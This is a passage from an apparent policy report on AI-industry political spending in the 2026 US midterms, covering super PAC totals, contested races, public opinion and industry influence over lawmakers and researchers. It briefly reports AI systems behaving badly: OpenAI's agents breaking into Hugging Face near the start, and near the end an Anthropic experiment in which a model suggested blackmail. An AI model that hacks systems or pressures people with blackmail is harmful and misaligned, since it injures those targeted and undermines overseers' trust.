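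Disputes over data centres fit the timing better. NDTV Profit cites them and a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks as reasons for growing concern during the year, and reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development. CBS found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, and that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre nearby. Local disputes might turn people against AI, or people who already dislike AI might be more likely to object to a data centre. Comparing the same people's views before and after a company proposed a data centre near them would help distinguish these explanations.

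The hacking incidents probably also affected public opinion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In an October poll, more people rated hacking a high risk than any other danger listed, and majorities in every partisan and age group did so. No earlier poll used the same list, so it is unclear how many people already feared hacking.

Developers have warned the public about their own products too. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial in which Anthropic raised "hard questions" about AI. Warnings like these can spread further at no cost to the companies. On election night, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning that their own work risked human extinction. A developer's warning may persuade people who would distrust an activist, because the developer appears to speak against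 its own interest.

Political loyalty is another possible cause. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. President Trump has promoted AI and called warnings about it a hoax, which gives his opponents a reason to distrust AI unrelated to either side's advertising.

Paid warnings are a weaker explanation for the national trend. The Future of Life Institute's $8 million comes to about three cents for each American adult. Still, the campaign repeated fears that many people already had and could have made them stronger, an effect that would be hard to see in a poll. Extinction ranks low among people's fears, but the commercials were about children and work, so that ranking is weak evidence about their effect.

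The industry's advertising did not visibly improve opinion either. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in July that AI companies were starting new campaigns to win back the public. By November, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quoted the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes after the election as saying that the "beat China" message had failed to resonate where it needed to. Joynes's view is only one lobbyist's judgment, and opinion might have fallen further without the advertising. But the industry's side had tens of millions of dollars to spend and could not prevent a poor result.

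### Which risks people hear about

Money could change which risks people discuss without changing what they believe about any of them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants kept their concern about bias after reading about catastrophe because the researchers asked them about it. An editor with room for one AI story, or a senator with time for one hearing, has to choose among the risks. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot show whether stories about extinction displace stories about bias.

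*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Companies can get such coverage without paying a newspaper, because product launches give reporters something to write about, and a large company has plenty of launches and press officers. The study predates ChatGPT and covers one country, so its proportions may not describe American news in 2026. It also measured who appeared in the news, not whether readers believed them.

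Some of the articles that influencers promoted through Urban Legend were probably also paid for. Model Republic found that one conservative site, Trending Politics, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as sponsored. A reader who saw someone they followed share such an article on X could easily have mistaken it for ordinary news. These articles add to what people hear, but the investigation gives no evidence of how many opinions they changed.

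In 2026, spending often followed public attention instead of directing it. Build American AI focused first on state laws and added data centres after local opposition had made them a national issue. In October, the Center for AI Safety called for a slowdown, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation had put extinction back in the news without any campaign paying for it.

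## Whether spending decided elections in 2026

Advertising that barely changes national opinion can still decide an election when the candidates are a few thousand votes apart. The cryptocurrency industry tried to decide close races this way in 2024, and the donors behind Leading the Future copied its method closely.

### The Fairshake model

Fairshake, a super PAC financed by cryptocurrency companies, publicizes the size of its fund early so that lawmakers can take it into account before it spends anything. Supporting both parties protects the industry whoever wins, and heavy spending against a few opponents warns everyone else. In 2024 its network spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who wanted stricter rules on cryptocurrency, and he lost. Public Citizen calls such committees "corporate supremacist" because they put one industry's interests above those of any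 party or candidate, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Surges to Record-Shattering Levels*.

Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics. Leading the Future also has a separate arm for each party. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the Democratic arm, Think Big, praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while the Republican arm, American Mission, paid for the "MAGA warrior" commercial in Texas. Public First adopted the same structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

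The model may suit cryptocurrency better than AI, because few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency rules in 2024, while many had them about data centres by 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Brown ran again in 2026, campaigned on those feelings about data centres and won, and that the crypto super PAC spent heavily and lost badly.

### What the networks raised and spent

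Leading the Future announced that donors had committed $140 million, but its federal reports show much less. In its filing for 2025, it reported spending $11 million (Leading the Future, 2026). By 14 October 2026, it had received $76 million since its launch, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Nearly all of that still came from the same four people as in 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million between them. Koltai's higher figure of $125 million matches the network's claim from 2025, which included its nonprofits.

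Leading the Future had paid out $52.2 million by mid-October, but $47 million of this went to other committees, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Adding those transfers to the two arms' advertising spending would count the same money twice. Direct spending on candidates came to $27.4 million in the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million in the general election, according to Stan. Bloomberg's total of at least $54 million, which NDTV Profit reprinted, is about $17 million higher than those two figures combined. State races, staff, consultants and gifts to other groups could account for the difference.

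Public First's total of more than $63 million is harder to check because it is the group's own figure. According to Koltai, Public First Action, the nonprofit at the network's centre, gave $24.3 million to its three super PACs. Other donors gave a few million more, including over $2 million from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Sledge found in federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $23 million for Public First.

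More than half of the $63 million is therefore missing from these records. Some of it may have paid for the nonprofit's issue advertisements. Some went to allies, including $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Leading the Future disclosed slightly more spending for and against candidates in the primaries, so the claim that Public First outspent it depends on Public First's own accounting.

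The Guardrails Alliance, which also wants strict rules, is much smaller. Democratic organisers launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers, and it had nearly $400,000 at the end of that month. It later spent money against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, who both lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that it spent more than $1 million in each race, but UA.News's summary of the same TechCrunch article could be read as giving $1 million for both races together.

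Meta runs its own committees, which focus on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million through them. Federal totals exclude spending on state races, and Meta may have spent more or less than it planned.

| Spender | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | The group's own count, in NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Bloomberg's total, in NDTV Profit |
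| Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million | Federal records, counted by Sledge |
| All AI super PACs, 68 congressional seats | $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited by Stan |
| Guardrails Alliance | Over $1 million, perhaps over $2 million | UA.News; Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Meta's committees | $65 million planned | Press report from February 2026 |
| Fairshake | $166 million | Bloomberg's total, in NDTV Profit |
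| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Bloomberg's total, in NDTV Profit |

These tallies date from before the post-election reports, which super PACs had to file by 3 December. Totals can change a lot late in a campaign. MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, paid out $171 million between 15 October and 23 November, over a third of its $471 million for the year, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Enforcement is also weak. The Wesleyan Argus' *Who Really Won the 2026 Midterm Elections?* (2026) reports that four of the Federal Election Commission's six seats were empty, too many for it to rule on cases. A complaint about Leading the Future's use of Delaware corporations could therefore wait a long time.

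The two AI networks together reported $117 million, about 1% of the more than $11 billion spent on political advertising in this election cycle. Musk alone spent nearly four times as much. About $224 million of his money supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. According to Miller and colleagues, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, so less than half of their political money went through Leading the Future, and a study limited to AI super PACs would miss the rest. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts differently, and finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated committees and nonprofits, including Anthropic's gifts.

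### The primary in New York's 12th district

Representative Jerry Nadler's retirement opened a seat in Manhattan that Democrats win easily, so the Democratic primary on 23 June would in effect choose his successor. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent just over $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Bloomberg.

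Other totals for the race differ because they cover different groups. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores from all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules, which brings the total to $27 million. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks, for and against him, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million. That is a little less than Bloomberg's figure and more than half of Public First's disclosed spending on all primaries.

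Micah Lasher, the favourite, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Jack Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Outside money was almost even, with about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher. The $18 million includes $10 million that Michael Bloomberg gave to support Lasher.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group that OpenAI subpoenaed, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores told The Intercept that the spending drew more attention to AI as an issue. When Axios asked Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, about the defeat, he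 did not claim credit and said only that the group would keep backing supporters of a national framework. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused the result.

The early polls are weak evidence for Calvin's claim. Candidates for an open seat often start with little support because few voters know them, and Bores also had $19 million of friendly advertising. Some of that money probably came because Leading the Future had attacked him, but nobody can say how much. Daily polls from the weeks when each side began advertising would help separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the response. Without them, it is possible that $8.1 million of attacks made him lose a close race, or that he would have finished much further behind if the industry had ignored him.

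Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks fell short. Leading the Future did not stop a supporter of AI regulation from winning, and Public First could not say it had elected a champion. But Leading the Future may also have wanted to show other legislators that writing an AI law could hurt them politically. Bores's loss served that aim, even though the winner agreed with him.

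The attack also damaged Leading the Future's relations with its donors. Greg Brockman cancelled his second gift of $25 million in September after his employees protested over the Bores race. The gift would have raised the network's federal receipts by a third. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

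### Winning 41 of 48 and 10 of 17

Leading the Future could claim a better win rate than Public First. Soon after the election, Bloomberg counted 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) as having won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. The Wesleyan Argus, a student newspaper, later listed Mississippi among the states that had flipped to the Democrats, which would mean she lost and the final count was 41 or 42 out of 48.

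A network can reach such a win rate without changing a single vote. Suppose it backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and eight in toss-up races. Even if its advertising has no effect, it should expect about 39 winners from the safe seats and four from the toss-ups, or 43 out of 48. Leading the Future made similar choices, spending most of its general-election money on safe seats. Many of the candidates it supported had little record on AI. Kovacevich also notes that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who win most of the time.

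The New York primary also affects the two rates unevenly. Bores presumably counts as one of Public First's seven losers. Leading the Future opposed him without backing Lasher, so its largest known campaign against a candidate is not counted in its 48. Neither rate accounts for the size of contributions, so $300,000 given to a winner improves a rate as much as $5 million would.

According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The final share was probably a little higher, since spending on one Senate race in South Carolina reached $4.8 million, or 6% of the $79 million total for all AI super PACs. Most of the wins in November are therefore no test of the money's influence. The networks did spend on competitive primaries, where most of their $50.7 million went to races whose outcome was in doubt. In a safe seat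 the primary is often the only real contest, so a candidate whom a network helped in March could win easily in November and still owe the seat to that help.

Representative Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina is one race that Public First's spending could have decided. One of its committees spent more than $1.6 million on the primary, and Foushee narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, so even a modest effect from advertising could have been enough. But Foushee also had the advantages of an incumbent, and the result alone cannot show how she would have done without the money.

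### Darline Graham and the other contested races

Leading the Future had few successes in close races in the general election. In September it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, all states where Republicans usually win. Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so Senator Darline Graham probably looked like a safe choice. As her seat came under threat, American Mission and a new allied committee, Building the Future, raised spending on her to $4.8 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes $2.51 million of that to Building the Future. Bloomberg's $4.1 million total was probably an earlier count.

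Graham won 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost to Democrats.

These defeats don't necessarily mean that the money hurt the candidates, because the choice of races can mislead here too. A committee that sends extra money to candidates who are losing ground will often have made its largest payments to losers, even if the payments helped. The national swing to the Democrats was also strong enough to defeat Republicans backed by other donors. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. Brad Carson of Public First said that Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you", but Republicans backed by his own network also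 lost several races, and those losses don't show that supporting AI safety is unpopular.

A fairer test would compare Graham with Republican candidates in similar states who received no AI money. If she lost more support than they did, the association with data centres may have hurt her. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the donations from the effect of her own position on data centres.

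### What experiments show about campaign advertising

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) to test whether campaigns persuade voters. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare how they vote with how a similar group that wasn't contacted votes. The paper's best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

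Party labels explain much of this. By November most voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit rarely outweighs that preference. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and many voters know little else about them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels.

They found two exceptions in general elections. Contacting voters months before an election could change their minds at first, but the effect faded before the vote. Persuasion could also work when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and a campaign put great effort into finding the voters who would care. Attacks over data centres might fit the second exception better than most AI advertising does.

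Most of these experiments tested doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, and few tested television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied television advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). They compared places that saw more of one side's advertising with places that saw less, including neighbouring counties in different television markets. Advertising affected results, much more in contests for lower offices than in presidential elections. Without random assignment, their method is less able to rule out other differences between places, but it measures real campaigns on a much larger scale than the experiments.

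The timing of advertising also matters. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) persuaded a Texas governor's campaign to assign about $2 million of broadcast advertising at random across media markets. The ads moved voters strongly, but most of the effect soon disappeared. Money spent just before polling day should therefore help a candidate more than the same money spent early, unless the early spending also attracts donors or news coverage.

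These studies suggest that Leading the Future was right to concentrate on primaries, where its strategists thought money would do more to make candidates known. They don't show what happened in Manhattan, where voters saw heavy advertising from both sides and each extra advertisement probably had less effect than the one before. The studies also measured votes, while Leading the Future wanted favourable legislation, and a candidate can accept help in an election without adopting the donor's views.

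### Winners who disagreed with their backers

Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, is the clearest example. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, and he later backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. In Utah, Representative Ben McAdams was one of the network's largest beneficiaries. After the election he called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". His call for federal rules fits the network's aim of a national framework, but an industry group would not choose that warning.

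Representative Jimmy Panetta of California is closer to what the network hoped for. Its Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 on him, and he afterwards stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation. Nothing suggests the money changed his mind, since Leading the Future says it looks for candidates who already share its aims.

Public First supported two winning House candidates with long records on AI regulation, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Each had written a major state AI law, and Rutinel made his record central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th district. Their victories show that a candidate could sponsor such a law and still reach Congress. They are weak evidence that Public First's money got them elected, because both were already prominent politicians and the Democrats had an exceptionally good year.

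### Did the threat of spending change anyone's position?

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. Kovacevich describes the tactic more neutrally, as a signal to other politicians, and says Public First also sends one, that politicians who lead on AI regulation can count on support. A legislator watching Bores's race would have seen $8 million spent against him, but also $19 million spent for him.

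Most of the documented cases suggest that the spending did not deter politicians from supporting AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept defending his AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state senate and won. Lasher promised to pursue AI rules on the night he won, even though he had seen millions of dollars spent on attacking a rival who also wanted them. Donalds moved towards regulation even though the industry's network had supported him. No politician has publicly attributed a dropped bill or a changed vote to fear of Leading the Future.

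That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a politician who gave in would have good reason to keep quiet. To look for politicians who avoided the subject, researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after Leading the Future's attack on Bores, in states where the group was active and states where it wasn't. They would need to allow for rising public interest in AI, which probably increased the number of bills everywhere. Interviews with legislative staff could also identify bills that were considered but never introduced, which the records don't show.

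Early support could also shape the views of candidates who don't yet have a position on AI. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had said little about it. If the network's help got them elected and its experts then became the first people they consulted, they might form views in its favour from the start. Comparing the votes of its winning candidates with those of new members from similar districts who had no AI money would show whether this happens, but only once the new Congress votes on AI.

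There is better evidence that public opinion frightened the industry. Both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election, according to Miller and colleagues. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the election ended, so it did not hold back for lack of money. Campaign finance experts told The Intercept that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future explains its caution in the autumn by saying that money works better in primaries. The experiments on advertising support this, so fear may not have been the reason. But objections to the spending itself led to Brockman's and Conway's decisions.

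Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending. The Guardrails Alliance wants to strengthen that fear by opposing candidates the AI industry supports. For the 2028 presidential primaries, the Democratic National Committee requires candidates who want to join its debates to promise to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs or advocacy nonprofits buy to help them or to attack a Democratic rival, according to Libnanews. The pledge makes outside help embarrassing, but it cannot stop a group from advertising, and it does not cover advertisements that are only about policy. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

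## Whether industry controls the information lawmakers receive

Most newly elected politicians have to learn about AI from other people, regardless of who pays for their campaigns. Critics of the industry argue that companies' wealth has given them control of that expertise. To have control, companies would have to supply most of what officials know about AI or be able to keep contrary evidence from them. Either is hard to show in public comments or hearings, where people outside the industry supply plenty of evidence. The critics' claim is stronger for models that developers have not yet released.

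### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned in 2010 of "information capture", in which wealthy participants in federal rule-making gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues examined whether businesses do this in AI policy.

The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of official notices, and chose 40 proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They collected 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals. After they removed near-identical campaign letters and unreadable files, 2,664 remained.

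The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About four in five of the items the model extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those the researchers had marked. These mistakes would distort the comparison only if the model made more of them with some groups' comments than with others'.

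The researchers sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and other websites. Other websites made up more than half. The researchers compared groups' comments at equal length, because longer comments contain more citations. The rates in the table are relative to the rate for businesses, which is set to 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
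|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Not a statistically reliable difference from businesses.

Businesses cited less evidence overall than every other kind of organisation, but only civil society groups cited reliably more of all four types of evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies send informal comments and leave the legal argument to their associations. Counting businesses and trade associations together would narrow the gap, though universities and civil society groups would still cite much more research.

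Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the choices open to officials. Their data don't establish this, because they did not record what the comments asked for, and a campaigner can cite many sources that all support one policy.

Tran and colleagues also looked at how often organisations cite their own work. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, and 38 commenters made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities' own research made up 40% of the research they cited, against 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show the opposite. They had expected businesses to do so most because an earlier study of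 the food industry had found that pattern. Businesses did rely more on papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed, which accounted for 64% of their citations to their own research.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but they leave open whether companies influence rules. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a rule, so the researchers could not test what effect the comments had. Agencies also respond to comments without following them. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also reach agencies in ways other than written comments.

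Counting citations also misses information that only a company has. A developer could write, without citing anything, that a proposed test would delay each release by two months, and the agency may have no other source for the figure. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Businesses might cite little because they have little evidence, or because officials have to rely on what businesses tell them anyway.

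### Who speaks to Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the AI hearings since then. The results of smaller counts depend heavily on whom the researcher classifies as industry.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and gives industry's share as ten of 16. But the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight (38%) simply as technology industry. Including another five with past or present ties to the industry would bring the share to 62%. Two of those five, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and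 former OpenAI employee William Saunders, appeared at a hearing for insiders worried about the companies, so counting them as industry voices would be misleading. Only two of the 21 witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, worked for frontier developers.

Senator Chuck Schumer also held nine private "AI Insight Forums" in late 2023. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted 108 participants at the first six, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Industry was the largest group but not a majority, although "civil society" covers conservative and liberal think tanks, labour unions and civil-rights groups, which often disagree with one another.

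The balance of participants varied with the subject. Technology and defence companies dominated the forum on national security, which only two civil liberties groups and one union attended. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and most industry participants called for more government money for AI. The president of the engineers' union objected that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required strict oversight.

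The forum on extreme risks was more mixed. Its 17 participants included the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has funded the campaign for light regulation. Schumer asked each participant how likely a catastrophe was. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That is one participant's recollection of a private meeting, but it is a reason to tell lawmakers about experts' shareholdings as well as their job titles.

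Counting witnesses by employer can also miss industry influence. In September 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), the three witnesses Republicans invited all argued that it should. They came from the R Street Institute, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center, so a count by employer would find no industry witnesses. Their position doesn't show that they spoke for the industry. To learn whether industry money influenced them, researchers would have to find out who funds each institution and what each witness had argued before any industry funding began.

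Counts of who speaks to lawmakers can also understate industry's presence. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* complained that only three people at Schumer's first forum were researchers, ethicists or advocates, but one of those three was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

A company does not need most of the seats at a hearing if everybody present already shares its assumptions. Leach looked for such assumptions in 15 hours of testimony, grouping short passages, usually about three lines long, into themes. Three came up repeatedly:

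- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead in AI to protect American values, especially against China.

Leach's best evidence is that some claims became more certain as senators repeated them. At the first hearing, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability removed some policies from discussion. When Blumenthal addressed calls for a pause in development, he said he did not think a pause would happen.

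The order of events makes it less clear that senators learned these ideas from industry witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, as saying at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Leach also quotes a witness's warning about China's approach. Senator Chris Coons had raised the danger of AI built on the Chinese Communist Party's values a year earlier, at the first hearing. Both senators may have already held these beliefs before the hearings.

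People outside the companies shared the assumptions. Russell, an academic who had signed the open letter calling for a pause, told the subcommittee that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion. Blumenthal believed that AI could not be stopped but still wanted strict rules, and was promoting a plan to license AI developers at the time.

Leach presents representative passages chosen by one researcher. She or he does not report how often each assumption appeared, how often anyone challenged it, or whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way. Coding the same senators' speeches from before 2023 would help, as would checking whether their wording moved closer to that of witnesses they had just heard.

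Lawmakers also choose which experts to believe. Tran and colleagues cite a study of the science used by congressional committees and think tanks. It found that only 5% of the papers they cited were used on both sides of the party divide. If politicians pick evidence that suits their party, a company that pays for research may still be unable to get both parties to use it.

### Company money in universities

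Lawmakers can consult academics instead of company experts, but many academics have received money from the same companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the careers of computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Their list of 14 "Big Tech" companies included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Abdalla and Abdalla were able to establish the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics. Nineteen of them (58%) had received a grant or award from at least one of these companies. The figure rose to 32 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study.

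Those percentages exclude people with incomplete records. The 19 ethics researchers who had definitely received direct funding were 39% of all 49. A small award years ago also counts the same as a large current grant, and one paper was enough to classify someone as an ethics researcher. Ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than AI professors in general (48 of 83, also 58%). The figures show that company money was common throughout the field, but they don't show that companies singled out their potential critics.

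Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading academic AI conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to Big Tech. The exception was a workshop on financial services, and four of its organisers ran AI departments at large banks.

Universities have become more dependent on companies for research resources. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024 to companies, up from 60% a year earlier. Researchers associated with Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned 80% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, twice their share in 2019.

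The same edition of the AI Index found that universities still produced more of the most highly cited research than companies did. Academics without a data centre can study bias in a released model, write about liability law or invent a better test, but almost none can train a frontier model to see how a dangerous ability develops.

### Does funding change conclusions or only topics?

Tobacco companies used money in both ways. Their research council said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla write that most of this money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and that the council refused proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. The council could cite sound research on the basic biology of cancer as proof of its good intentions, while fewer scientists studied cigarettes.

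Research with industry ties is also more likely to have conclusions that favour the industry. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews of research on second-hand smoke for a 1998 article. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 review that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers had favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

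No study of AI has found an effect this clearly. Abdalla and Abdalla recorded who received money, but not what those people concluded. They say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents.

The claim that company money affects which topics AI researchers choose is more plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A professor who needs grants has a reason to propose work that a company might pay for. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this incentive favours treating fairness as a mathematical problem over asking whether anyone should build a particular system. But they don't compare the topics that funded and unfunded professors chose, and many computer scientists would prefer mathematical questions whoever paid them.

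The most direct evidence that industry influences researchers' conclusions comes from leaked documents, which showed that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research. Those scientists were employees, so the documents aren't evidence that professors with Google grants received similar instructions. Abdalla and Abdalla describe professors who published views that suited an industry, then received its money and published more of the same, so the money seems to have helped spread their opinions without changing them.

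A better test is possible in AI because many researchers evaluate the same released models. Someone could compare whether company-funded and independent researchers found the same model to be dangerous or biased, and to what degree, after adjusting for the tests each group chose. The same comparison would work for researchers funded by AI safety donors.

### What only developers can see

Officials would depend on developers for information even if no company employed a lobbyist or paid a professor. A developer may use a model internally for months before release, and during that time only its own staff and people it invites can examine the model.

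Suppose a developer reports that its new model could not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. To judge that claim, an official would need to know how hard the testers tried, whether they switched off the model's safeguards, which tests the company ran but didn't report, and whether a later version of the model did better. Without those details, even an accurate report could mislead the official.

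Facebook is an example of how long such information can stay hidden. When Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that the company had not done enough to prevent abuse, he did not mention that employees had discussed other companies breaking Facebook's rules on collecting data. Abdalla and Abdalla report that leaked emails later revealed these discussions and named Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of the Facebook data scandal.

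Developers' control of information can make AI look more dangerous as well as safer. Some of the most alarming findings come from the companies themselves, including Anthropic's experiment in which a model suggested blackmail. A developer could select alarming results to impress investors or to justify rules that would burden its competitors. Officials who cannot run their own tests have no good way to detect selection in either direction.

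Outside academics also depend on companies for access. Abdalla and Abdalla write that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies let researchers into systems they treat as trade secrets, and that accepting this access creates a conflict of interest. They suggest laws that would force companies to admit independent researchers. California's SB 53 gives the state some information but not direct access. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but the developers still carry out the assessments and write the summaries.

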